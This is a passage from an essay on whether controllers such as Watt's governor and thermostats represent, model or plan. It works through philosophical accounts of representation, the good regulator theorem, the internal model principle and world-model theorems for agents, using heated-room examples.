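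Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day*, adopts an answer from the philosopher Nielsen, who solved the pendulum equation for the speed:

s² = (acceleration of θ + (g/l) sin θ + r × rate of change of θ) / (cos θ sin θ)

Chemero's equations give the exact speed of the spindle at any instant from the angle of the arms and how they are moving. An angle of 52° by itself could occur at 57, 60 or 63 turns a minute, but only one of these speeds also fits the arms' movement. On this view, the equations don't compete with the representational account, because they specify what the arms represent.

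The trouble is that the valve can't use most of this information. The linkage sets the valve's opening by the angle alone, so at 52° the valve is equally open whether the arms are rising or falling. Bechtel points out that the valve is closing in one case and opening in the other. That is true, but how much steam gets through depends on how far open the valve is. If being used by the valve is what makes the arms a representation, they represent the speed only as well as the angle alone allows, and the exact speed is available only to an observer who has the formula. (The formula also fails when the arms hang straight down, because it then divides by zero.)

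Bechtel attributes to Haselager and colleagues the objection that representations may help people understand the governor even if it contains none. He replies that a controller is the part of a mechanism that makes other parts respond to conditions, and that it can do this only by carrying information about those conditions. In this later account, any process in a controller that carries information and helps to regulate the plant is a representation. It no longer matters whether Watt or anybody else designed the arms for that purpose.

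By that standard, the bimetal coil represents the temperature, and the sensor in almost any working feedback loop represents what it measures. But this is close to being true by definition, and people who deny that governors represent anything usually mean something more demanding by "represent".

Van Gelder suggested that minds may resemble the governor more than they resemble a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory. Eliasmith (1997) objects in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that a Turing machine belongs to a precisely defined class of systems that mathematicians can prove equivalent, while the governor is a single device, and nobody has said what would make a brain relevantly similar to it.

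Eliasmith agrees with van Gelder that the governor doesn't represent anything. But minds do represent things, and van Gelder allowed for this by accepting that a dynamical system's paths and resting states can be representations. Eliasmith asks why the governor wouldn't then count as representing too. Van Gelder seems to have no good answer, because the angle at which the governor's arms come to rest is a resting state of this kind.

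### The shopping list and the detective's record

So far the question has been whether the arms describe the engine, but a set point doesn't seem to describe anything. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration of the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same. But suppose both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing his record, but the man can't correct his by changing the shopping list, because his mistake is in what he bought.

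Philosophers later used the term "direction of fit" for this difference between a record, which is supposed to fit the world, and a list, which the world is supposed to fit.

A set point looks like a shopping list, which the world is supposed to match, and a sensor reading looks like a record, which is supposed to match the world. When the room is at 18 °C and the dial is at 20, the heater warms the room and nothing changes the dial. When a candle near the sensor makes it read 20 in a room at 17, the reading is wrong. A proportional controller can consistently fall short of its set point, but this doesn't make the set point inaccurate, just as a shopping list isn't inaccurate because the shopper always buys nine of the ten eggs on it.

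The controller's subtraction does not distinguish between them, however. A reading of 17 with a set point of 20 produces the same command as a reading of 18 with a set point of 21. The difference comes from what the rest of the loop does with the result. Suppose a recording instrument stores a number and at each step adds 0.4 × (reading − stored number) to it. If it starts with 20 in a room that stays at 18, the stored number goes to 19.2, then 18.72, then 18.43. The instrument calculates the same difference as the thermostat, apart from the sign, and multiplies it by the same 0.4, but it uses the result to change the stored number, while the thermostat uses it to change the room. A stored 20 is therefore like a record in the instrument and like a list in the thermostat, and an engineer could tell which it is from the wiring without asking what anybody wanted.

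The man with the margarine made a mistake because he had agreed to follow the list. Nothing in the wiring makes a room at 18 °C a mistake of that kind, and the heater hasn't made one either, because it did exactly what its formula requires. Someone who thinks that a list must be something one can disobey will say that the set point is a list only for the householder.

### Describing and directing at once

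The governor's arms respond to the speed and also move the valve, so they don't fit either half of Anscombe's example. In 1995 Millikan argued that many of the simplest representations both describe the world and direct action. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come. The chicks don't have to work out what to do by combining a belief about food with a desire for it. Millikan thinks these representations are more basic than separate beliefs and desires. A creature with only descriptions would need something else to make it act on them.

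The closed contacts in an old thermostat are a good candidate for a representation. They close because the room is colder than the setting, and closing them lights the furnace, so their closing could mean both "too cold" and "burn". The bend in the metal strip doesn't have this double meaning, because its effect depends on the lever. A strip bent by a 14 °C room lights the furnace if the lever is at 20, but does nothing if the lever is at 10. The bend is closer to a pure description of the room and the lever's position is closer to a pure instruction, while the contacts combine the two.

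The heated room's controller divides up in the same way. Its reading of 14 doesn't determine any particular action until the circuit subtracts it from 20, but the resulting command, 2.4, both depends on how cold the room is and produces the heat. The governor has no separate dial, so from the start the angle of its arms both depends on the engine's speed and moves the throttle valve. Calling the angle a representation of speed leaves out its effect on the valve. This helps to explain why van Gelder found the description odd, but it doesn't show that the arms represent nothing.

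### Does a thermostat expect the room to be warm?

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats goals as a kind of prediction. It holds that a brain continually predicts what its senses will deliver, and that it can reduce the errors either by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Proponents usually say that a creature's model predicts the states it needs, such as being fed. This is their answer to the objection that a creature whose only aim was to avoid surprises would sit in a dark room.

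Baltieri and Buckley (2019) argue in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* that the model that makes the predictions can be a rough summary of how sensing and acting are linked, and doesn't have to be an accurate picture of the world. The summary is combined with expectations of desired states, and the creature's actions then bring those states about.

The heated room shows how little this can require. Suppose the controller "predicts" a reading of 20 °C, and its error is scored as ½(20 − T)² when the reading is T. Below 20 °C, this score falls at a rate of 20 − T per degree as the room warms. If a degree of extra heating makes the room one degree warmer at the next step, a controller that takes small steps towards a lower score will add, say, 0.1 × (20 − T) to its heating each time. The running total in the controller with integral action grows in the same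 way.

Calling 20 °C a prediction is odd, though, because the number stays the same even when the room is at 10 °C. The loop changes the room to match the number, so by that test the number is still a goal. Active inference can describe goals and beliefs in the same mathematics, but it still needs a distinction between numbers that change to fit the readings and numbers that don't.

In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg applied the theory to Watt's governor. They wrote down a model of a steam engine on which the governor's movements count as perceiving and acting to reduce errors of prediction. They didn't conclude that the governor contains this model. In their view the model is a description for an observer, and nearly any system can have one. The leaky shed supports them, because its drift reduces ½(outside − T)² in just the same way,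 so it could be said to expect the temperature outdoors. (Some theorems about regulation and models make stronger claims.)

### More demanding standards

Perhaps the arms and the coil qualify as representations only because the standard is too low. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what job a part has to do to count as a representation, a question philosophers call the job-description challenge. Tonneau (2011) reviews the book in *Metaphor and Truth* and repeats its comparison with a pump. If a biologist claimed to have found a pump in some organism, but the thing only absorbed a chemical, it would be more like a sponge. Similarly, Ramsey thinks many things scientists call representations only respond reliably to something and pass on the effect.

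Ramsey's example is the firing pin of a gun. It moves when somebody pulls the trigger, it sets off the cartridge, and gunmakers put it there to connect the two, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Having a designer doesn't make something a representation either. Ramsey imagines planting a tree for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the sun's position, and the tree is there because of that connection, but the shadow doesn't represent the sun's position, because Ramsey uses it only as shade.

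The governor's arms don't seem to do anything that a firing pin doesn't. Bechtel could reply that the pin isn't part of a controller, while the arms help to keep a quantity steady. That explains why the arms are useful, but not why the governor's use of a cause and its effect should count as standing in for something when the gun's doesn't.

Ramsey does accept the parts of an inner model as representations when a system uses the model in place of the real thing, as when a rat finds its way through a maze using a map in its brain. To meet this standard, the governor would need something like a small engine inside it for testing valve settings before applying them. Tonneau suspects that Ramsey's argument applies even to the rat's map. A paper map represents a place because people use it as a map, and there is nobody inside the rat to use its brain map that way.

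Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio thought van Gelder's example was too easy. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), they argued that some tasks need representation because the thing that matters is absent, as in planning a journey or wondering what would have happened if one had stayed at home. Others need it because the relevant things have nothing physical in common, as in picking out the valuable objects in a room. The speed of an engine always acts on the spindle, and the air of a room always acts on the coil, so neither device has to respond to something absent.

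A set point of 20 °C corresponds to something absent, since the room isn't at 20 °C while the heater is still warming it. But the set point doesn't track anything, and it would be the same if the room never reached that temperature. A better candidate for a representation is the timer in a thermostat that turns itself up at six every morning. The timer keeps pace with the day even in a cupboard where no sunlight reaches it. After a power cut it can be an hour slow, and then the house warms up at seven.

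Animals have such timers too. In fruit flies, Bechtel explains, cells make a protein called PER, which moves into the cell's nucleus and shuts down its own production. As the protein breaks down, production starts again, and the cycle takes about a day. It keeps going without daylight, and the flies use it to emerge from their pupae at dawn. Unlike the governor, the house's timer and the fly's clock both guide behaviour by a condition they are not in contact with. Clark and Toribio were thinking mainly of reasoning, so they might think this test is too easy to pass.

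The governor may meet the standard for representation in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For Shea, a system represents if it produces some outcome in a wide range of circumstances, if design, learning or natural selection helps explain why it does, and if it succeeds by using inner states suitably related to the world. The governor keeps an engine's speed nearly steady under many loads, Watt built it to do so, and it works because its arms rise as the engine speeds up.

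Shea's account also helps decide whether the arms represent speed or load. Weinberger argues that the governor's neglected achievement is to match the supply of steam to the load. Once the engine has settled, a given arm angle goes with a particular load as reliably as with a particular speed. Similarly, once the heated room has settled, a reading of 18 goes with 10 °C outside and a reading of 16 goes with freezing weather. Shea counts only the correlation that most directly explains the system's success. The arms go with the load only because the speed does, and the reading goes with the weather only because the indoor temperature does, so the arms would represent the speed and the reading would represent the indoor temperature. But Shea also expects the inner states to take part in a computation, and one angle moving one valve is about the simplest process that could count as one.

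Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the whole approach in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Enactivists explain minds through an organism's activity in its surroundings instead of through inner pictures of those surroundings. Hutto and Myin argue that a state has content only if it can be true or accurate, and that reliable correlation, however strong, is not enough to make truth possible. On their view, natural selection can explain why an animal responds to a sign, but not how the sign could be true or false. They think that content arises only with language and shared practices. A review on the blog Brains, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, calls it highly dubious that nothing natural could bridge the gap between an animal's signals and language, and raises the question of whether Hutto and Myin would mind if scientists called the signals "schmepresentations" instead.

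Whether the thermostat supports Hutto and Myin depends on how it goes wrong. If the contacts corrode and the furnace won't light, the thermostat is broken, but nothing in it is false. The candle is a harder case for them, because every part works as the maker intended and the house is still cold. The natural explanation is that the reading is wrong about the room. Hutto and Myin could answer that the reading is right about the air beside the sensor, and that it is supposed to be about the room only because people make and buy thermostats to heat rooms, which is a shared practice of the kind they have in mind. That answer works for thermostats but not for the nerve endings in a lizard's skin, which nobody made or bought and in which a patch of hot rock can cause much the same error.

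## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

Anyone who works out the heated room's commands in advance has to know how quickly the room loses heat, because the second command depends on how warm the first one makes the room. A controller that fixes a command sequence before acting, as Shakey did, likewise needs an internal model to predict what its commands will do. A model is a structure whose internal relations are close enough to those of the thing modelled to allow prediction.

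The thermostat's formula, 0.4(20 − T), leaves out the room's drift, so the thermostat seems to have no model of the room and no way to plan with one. But several theorems appear to show that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. If they do, either the thermostat is a bad controller or it contains a model that isn't apparent from its formula.

### A theorem that proves less than its title

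In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who designs a regulator, such as one for air traffic, must first model the system it will control. They also hoped to give brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain that keeps its owner alive would then have to model its surroundings.

In their set-up, the regulator's action and the state of the system together determine an outcome. They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose it is 0, 10 or 20 °C outside on different days, and each morning a regulator chooses how much to heat the room at every step. Heating it by 2, 1 or 0 degrees per step, respectively, keeps the room at 20 °C, so the outcomes have zero entropy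 if the regulator always chooses the matching amount.

The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never lets the same state of the system lead to different outcomes. Suppose it is always 10 °C outside, and the regulator sets the heating to 1.0 on 70% of days and to 0.9 on the rest. The room is then at 20 °C on most days and 19 °C on the others, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.88 bits. Setting the heating to 1.0 on 80% of days lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. Making an uneven split more uneven always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that produces different outcomes from the same state cannot be optimal.

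If an optimal regulator takes different actions at different times in the same state, those actions must all produce the same outcome, so it could always take the same one without doing any worse. It would then follow a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators follow no such rule. A regulator could toss a coin each morning to choose between a gas heater and an equally powerful electric one, and the house would be just as warm. They dismiss these regulators as "unnecessarily complex", but because such regulators exist, the "every" in the paper's title is too strong. The word "good" is doubtful too, since a regulator that held the house at exactly 5 °C every day would also have an entropy of zero.

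The word "model" is the most questionable part of the claim, because it covers any rule that assigns one action to each state, even a rule that assigns the same action to all of them. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole however the player hits it. The simplest regulator always holds the putter at the same angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a function of the hole's position only in the sense that it is the same for every position, and nobody would call it a model of where the hole is.

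The heated room's controller passes as well, because 0.4(20 − T) gives one command for each temperature. By this definition any control law is a model, whether or not anyone could use it to predict anything. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains what the proof does support. An optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness acts just as it would if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its action from that. It doesn't follow that it works out anything. (Wentworth goes on to offer a condition under which a regulator really must build a model internally.)

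Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error, which is how a thermostat works, "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. For example, a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat if the blood cools. But when icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain gets warmer without cooling first. This is a good argument for detecting disturbances early, but a fixed reflex that warms the muscles when the skin is cold would do that without a model.

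### The integrator as a model of the weather

In 1976, the control theorists Francis and Wonham published the internal model principle, a more careful result about a narrower class of controllers. They considered linear systems in which the controller has to bring the error to zero in the long run, even if some of the system's properties change slightly. They proved that such a controller must use feedback from the controlled variable, and that its feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and the reference signal.

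The heated room's controller with integral action fits this description. When it is 10 °C outside, its running total, I, stays at 1.0, matching the heat the room loses each step. If the outside temperature suddenly falls to 5 °C, the loss rises to 1.5 and the room starts to cool.

| Step | Temperature | Error | Running total I | Command u | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.5 |
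| 1 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 19.25 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 19.18 |
| 3 | 19.18 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.46 | 19.21 |
| 4 | 19.21 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 19.31 |

The room soon returns to 20, and I settles at 1.5. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but anyone who knew how the room loses heat could work out the outdoor temperature from I.

The principle concerns how I changes more than its value. In steady weather, the next outdoor temperature equals the present one. While the error is zero, the integrator follows the same rule, because it adds nothing to I. This is a very simple model, but it is the right one for steady weather.

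The controller fails in other weather. Suppose it gets one degree colder outside at every step of an evening. The heat needed then rises by 0.1 a step, and the integrator's value, I, can rise that fast only if the error is 1, so the room stays at 19. To bring it back to 20, engineers would add a second integrator to track how fast the need for heat is growing. Together, the two integrators follow the rule for steadily changing weather.

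*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version that doesn't require the system to be linear. The heated room satisfies all four of this version's assumptions if the weather is steady.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Internal stability | The outside world ends up determining the states of the plant and the controller | With 10 °C outside, the room always ends at 20 and I at 1.0 |
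| Perfect regulation | The error goes to zero and stays there | The room rests at exactly 20 |
| Error feedback | While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state | I changes by 0.1 × error, so it stays where it is |
| Detectability | The controller's states are enough to tell the states of the outside world apart | Each outdoor temperature leads to a different I |

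From these, Wonham derives that the controller's states copy those of the outside world, with a different controller state for each state of the world. A second result replaces the assumption of error feedback with a requirement that regulation stay perfect when the system's properties vary. Error feedback and the internal model then both follow. This requirement rules out a heater fixed at 1.0, which keeps the room at 20 °C without feedback when it is 10 °C outside, but not after someone insulates the walls.

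The principle doesn't apply to the proportional controller, because that controller leaves the room two degrees below its target. Even the integrator models only the weather, not the room. It stores a value for the heat that the room will lose in the next step at 20 °C if the weather stays the same. The controller can't use that value to predict how warm the room would be after a command of 4, so it still couldn't compute a command sequence.

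### Objections to the principle

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, think that some of the principle's assumptions are too strong. The error-feedback assumption requires the controller to stop responding to the plant once the plant is on target. But if the target is a range, say 19.5 to 20.5 °C, and random draughts keep disturbing the room, the controller has to respond while the temperature is still inside the range to keep it there.

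They find another assumption even harder to justify. In the version they examine, each state of the outside world must go with exactly one resting state of the whole system. Suppose the heated room's integrator ignores errors smaller than half a degree, as a designer might well choose to reduce wear on the heater. Then the integrator's value, I, can rest at 1.0 with 10 °C outside and the room at 20 °C, or with 12 °C outside and the room at 20.4 °C. That value no longer identifies the outside temperature, though the room is comfortable in both cases.

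The theorem may also assume its own conclusion. A reader of *The internal model principle: a straightforward explanation* suggested this, and its author replied that it sounded about right. On that account, the interesting claim is that the assumptions hold for real controllers when they are working properly. This is a fair defence of the principle in the heated room, but it means an engineer has to check the assumptions for each controller, and that check, more than the theorem, establishes that the controller contains a model.

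Thobani objects to what the principle counts as a model. One of Thobani's examples is a bicycle's suspension spring, with the ground as the outside world. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the wheel, and the ground gradually levels out so that all four assumptions hold. But the spring's information about the ground comes from the ground itself, moment by moment. If someone lifted the bicycle, the spring would not keep compressing and stretching as if it were still going over bumps.

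Thobani's other example has no such contact with the outside. High and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock also contains a clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions. The rock's position and the clock's state are together enough to work out the height of the present wave, so the rock's states, suitably grouped, correspond to the waves' states. Thobani denies that the rock has a model, partly because nobody could use it to predict waves without an endless list of which clock states go with which height. But with waves this simple, someone who could count the ticks would only need to know whether the number was even. Thobani's other reason, that the rock does nothing with the correspondence, is better.

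Thobani proposes that a genuine model makes predictions that a controller or a person can use to succeed at something. The integrator meets this standard better than the spring or the rock does. If someone held the sensor at 20 °C, the integrator's value, I, would stay at 1.0. The heater uses this value, so it would go on replacing the lost heat until the weather changed and the value became wrong.

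### Does a rule count as a model?

The proportional thermostat has no integrator, and people on LessWrong argued at length about whether it has any model at all. In *Without models*, Kennaway held that a thermostat contains a rule and no model. Kennaway used "model" to mean something whose parts relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding parts of the world. The designer needs such a model to know, for example, that the heater should come on when the room is cold and not when it is warm, but the thermostat only has to follow the rule.

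Kennaway wrote a simulated six-legged robot that walks over hilly ground to particles of food, using 44 proportional controllers. It calculates where its feet are from its joint angles and limb lengths, so Kennaway allows that it has a small model of its own body. But no part of its control program corresponds to the hills or to the simulated wind that pushes it, although people who see it go round the side of a hill tend to think it planned the route.

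Critics replied that a controller has a model of its environment whenever there is mutual information between the two, meaning that knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if four outdoor temperatures are equally likely, identifying the actual one takes two bits of information, which a controller's state can provide once the room has settled.

| Outside | Reading, proportional control | Reading, integral control | Running total, integral control |
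|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 17 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 19 | 20 | 0.5 |

With proportional control, the reading identifies the weather, but with integral action the reading never varies, so it carries no information about the weather, and both bits of that information are in the running total. This helps to explain the internal model principle. A controller that removes every trace of a disturbance from the room has to keep a trace of it somewhere else to go on cancelling it.

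A thermometer in an unheated shed carries two bits of information about the weather but controls nothing. Kennaway was willing to call the bend of a thermostat's metal strip a trivial model of the temperature, with one variable and no structure. A thermometer has the same model, so the model can't explain the thermostat's control. The rule that connects the reading to the heater explains it.

The critics' definition explains the fit between a device's wiring and its surroundings. Most ways of wiring a sensor to a heater would fail to keep a room warm, so when a device succeeds, some process must have produced that fit. For the thermostat, the process was somebody's design work, though whether the designer's reasoning belongs to the device is a separate question. Kennaway's definition explains what a device can do when it has to go beyond its present reading, such as trying out a command before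 issuing it. A command sequence depends on this ability, so Kennaway's definition is more useful for asking whether a thermostat can plan.

Some critics preferred to talk about an implicit model, meaning the assumptions under which a controller would be the best one possible. For example, if a householder keeps turning up the dial on a proportional thermostat, the room's temperature lags behind the setting, as if the controller had assumed that the dial would stay still. One critic pointed out that engineers can diagnose a faulty device someone else designed by asking what it would have to assume and where that assumption fails. Kennaway thought that "implicit" here just means that there is no model. The diagnosis is useful, but the engineer makes it, and the thermostat's behaviour fits many sets of assumptions.

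AI researchers have not settled on a meaning for "world model" either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous". People apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the results of actions, and one can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing a model.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proves a theorem for the information-based definition. He measures regulation by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a record of the controlled variable. A week of temperatures from an unheated room takes a fairly long program, because the temperature follows the weather, while a record that reads 20 every minute takes a very short one. Ruffini proves that the more a regulator shortens this program, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share a lot of information.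 Because the result is only about likelihood, it doesn't rule out a regulator that works by luck.

### A thermostat with two states

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every regulator by changing what it means to have a model. It describes the agent and its environment as two machines. The agent's state determines its action. That action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and the agent's sensor reading. The reading and the agent's old state then determine the agent's new state.

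An on-off thermostat in a simplified room is small enough to work through completely. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches off at 21 degrees or above, switches on at 19 or below, and stays as it was at 20.

An observer first chooses the good set, which contains the combinations of thermostat state and room temperature that count as success. Suppose it contains every combination with the room at 19, 20 or 21. A system that starts in the good set can still leave it, because if the room is at 21 with the thermostat on, it will next be at 22. The observer therefore looks for a regulating set, a group of combinations inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. This room has one with four combinations, which the system cycles through forever: on at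 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

Two more definitions derive beliefs and wishes from these sets. For each thermostat state, the belief map lists the temperatures paired with it in the regulating set, and the normative map lists those paired with it in the good set.

| Thermostat | Belief map | Normative map |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19, 20 or 21 |

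Virgo and colleagues interpret the belief map as what the thermostat believes about the room. To count as beliefs, these have to change as a sensible person's would. If someone thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it for one step, they will expect 20 or 21. If the reading is then 21, they will conclude that the room is at 21. The thermostat has switched off by then, so its belief is "20 or 21". This is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details.

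They prove that an agent is a good regulator, in the sense of having a regulating set inside the good set, exactly when it also regulates well by its own attributed beliefs and wishes. The proof matches three pairs of conditions:

- The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently. If a temperature is possible according to the agent's present state, the next temperature must be possible according to its next state, and this is also what it means for the system to stay in the set.
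- The regulating set has at least one member exactly when the agent has at least one state in which it believes something possible.
- The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when, in every state, all the temperatures that the agent believes possible are ones that it wants.

The proof is short because the maps are the two sets "in disguise", as Virgo and colleagues put it. The theorem therefore shows that anyone who describes the thermostat as regulating the room can also consistently describe it as having beliefs about the room, but it doesn't reveal any hidden part of the thermostat.

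### The doorstop

The theorem covers every regulator, including very simple ones. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which achieves its goal merely by existing. It has only one state, so the theorem attributes to it a single belief that never changes, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. They call such a model trivial and don't think anyone needs to take it seriously. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The beliefs the theorem attributes to the detective would change with what the detective finds out.

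In the heated room, the equivalent of the doorstop is a heater stuck at 1.0 degree a step. When it is 10 °C outside, this heater keeps a room that starts between 19 and 21 within that range indefinitely, so it counts as a good regulator under those conditions. Its only belief, which never changes, is that the room is between 19 and 21. The two-state thermostat's beliefs are only slightly more informative, because they differ only in whether they include 19 or 21.

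Virgo and colleagues also use trivial models to explain apparent counterexamples such as Braitenberg's vehicles, which perform their tasks with no visible model. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't support the practical lesson that Conant and Ashby drew. Virgo and colleagues agree that their theorem gives a designer no reason to start by building a model.

They also emphasise that much depends on the observer, who has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. If the observer of the two-state thermostat counts 18 to 22 as good instead, the largest regulating set has eight members. The observer then attributes to the thermostat, when it is on, the belief that the room is anywhere from 18 to 21. The attributed goal and beliefs have changed without any change to the device.

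But not every choice of good temperatures gives a regulating set. If only 20 and 21 count as good, there is none, because the thermostat always lets the room cool to 19 before switching on. An observer can still say that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 or 21, but would have to add that it fails.

Baltieri and colleagues connect this kind of belief with the internal model principle. They say one system models another if the states of the second map onto those of the first in a way that is consistent with how both change. They prove that such an internal model has a Bayesian interpretation, in which each controller state stands for a set of possibilities and changes as beliefs should. In the heated room at rest, I = 1.0 would stand for the belief that it is 10 °C outside, and I = 1.5 for the belief that it is 5 °C.

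The beliefs in this interpretation never respond to observations, which is odd for anything Bayesian. This is because the principle describes the controller only after the error has gone to zero, when it no longer responds to the plant. In the room, the integrator adjusts to the change in the weather while the temperature is below 20, so the part that looks most like learning is over before the principle applies.

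### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about much more capable agents. It defines a world model as an estimate of how probable each next state is, for every state and action. A planner could use such a model to compute a command sequence, but it couldn't do this with the beliefs attributed to a doorstop.

Richens and colleagues study agents that accept many different goals, including sequences such as "reach A, then reach B". On every goal with up to n steps, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They show that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct a model of its environment.

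Their method is to ask either-or questions. Suppose that pressing a switch lights a stove 70% of the time. A researcher gives the agent a choice of two tasks. It can press a green button and then have the stove light at most k times in 100 tries, or press a red button and then have it light more than k times. If k is 90, a competent agent presses green, and if k is 50, it presses red. Its choice changes when k is near 70, which tells the researcher the probability. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most:

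√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps gives an estimate within 0.065 of P. An agent that succeeds half as often gives one within about 0.092.

Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

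None of this applies to the thermostat. The only instruction it accepts is a dial setting, so a researcher can't ask it an either-or question. Nor can the researcher learn about the room from how the thermostat responds to each reading, because its formula is the same whether the walls leak or are perfectly insulated. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal whatever the probabilities are, so its choices need not contain any information about them.

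Richens and colleagues point out that, even for the agents it covers, the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In principle, an agent could be an enormous table of responses from which a researcher could extract a model, even though no part of the agent works like one. By Kennaway's definition, that agent might have no model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that the agent need only handle goals that offer two alternatives, although the number of these goals it must succeed at still grows exponentially with their length. By contrast, a thermostat's dial offers a few dozen goals, all of them temperatures.

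## Is a controller's output a plan that is known before it is carried out?

A thermostat has no model for working out its later commands, but each command still comes before the heat it produces. Under the T-REX definition, planning is any computation that determines an action towards a goal, so a thermostat makes a small plan at every step and then carries it out. Whether most people would say it has a plan depends on whether "plan" means the next command, the control law or a sequence of commands.

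### The next command

When the heated room is at 10 °C, its controller computes a command of 4 and sends it to the heater, a fraction of a second before the heat is produced. Coming first doesn't make the command a plan, because every cause comes before its effect. A gun's trigger moves before the gun fires, and people don't call that movement a plan for the shot. In an old thermostat, there is no gap between the command and the action, because the contacts light the furnace by touching.

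A person can also have a plan without acting on it. A website could ask for your room's temperature, T, apply the controller's formula, 0.4(20 − T), and display the result as a recommended heater setting. If T is 10, the website displays 4, which is advice you can ignore. If a wire carries the same 4 to a heater, it is a command. A route-finding program also only gives advice. It compares many routes and displays one, which is clearly a plan, but it doesn't steer the car. The thermostat's 4 does drive a heater, but it covers only one step, and the controller never compared it with any other number.

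A designer could make commands known further ahead by having the controller announce each one early and later issue it unchanged. This makes the control worse because each command then responds to an old reading, so a good feedback controller sets each command as late as it can. If the heated room's controller announces its commands one step ahead, the room overshoots its resting temperature of 18 °C by about 1.3 degrees before settling. If it announces them five steps ahead, the room keeps swinging between too warm and too cold without settling.

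### What the law settles in advance

The control law exists before any command, but it doesn't contain the future commands. The formula 0.4(20 − T) determines what the controller will do if the room is at 15 °C, but not whether the room will ever be at 15 °C. To turn the law into a list of commands, a person also needs the room's starting temperature, the rate at which it leaks heat and the outdoor temperature at every step. The controller gets the starting temperature from its sensor, but it has neither the leak rate nor the outdoor temperatures.

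Anyone who has all these facts can deduce the whole list, which may be what people mean when they say that a thermostat's behaviour is laid down in advance. A physicist can also deduce where a thrown stone will land, though the stone has no plan. What an outsider could deduce about a device is different from what the device stores and what it computes before acting. The three heaters below can send identical commands in an undisturbed room.

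| Heater | What it stores from the start | What it computes before each command |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A list of commands | Nothing |
| Simple feedback | A control law | One command |
| Replanning | A model of the room and a cost to minimise | A list of commands, of which it uses one |

LaValle counts a control law as a plan, and people make plans of this kind too. Someone may plan to cycle to work if it is dry and take the bus if it rains. They know this plan beforehand without knowing which half they will carry out. But they have probably also thought about the result of each choice, such as arriving at work dry, and the thermostat's law includes nothing like that.

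### A heater that replays a list

Suppose a householder records the feedback heater's commands on a day when it is 10 °C outside, and programs a second heater to replay them. The replay heater's list is 4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and so on down to 0.8, where it stays. While it is 10 °C outside, either heater brings the room from 10 °C to 18 °C by the same steps. Then the outdoor temperature falls to 5 °C.

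| Steps after the fall | Replay command | Replay temperature | Feedback command | Feedback temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.80 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 17.5 | 1.00 | 17.5 |
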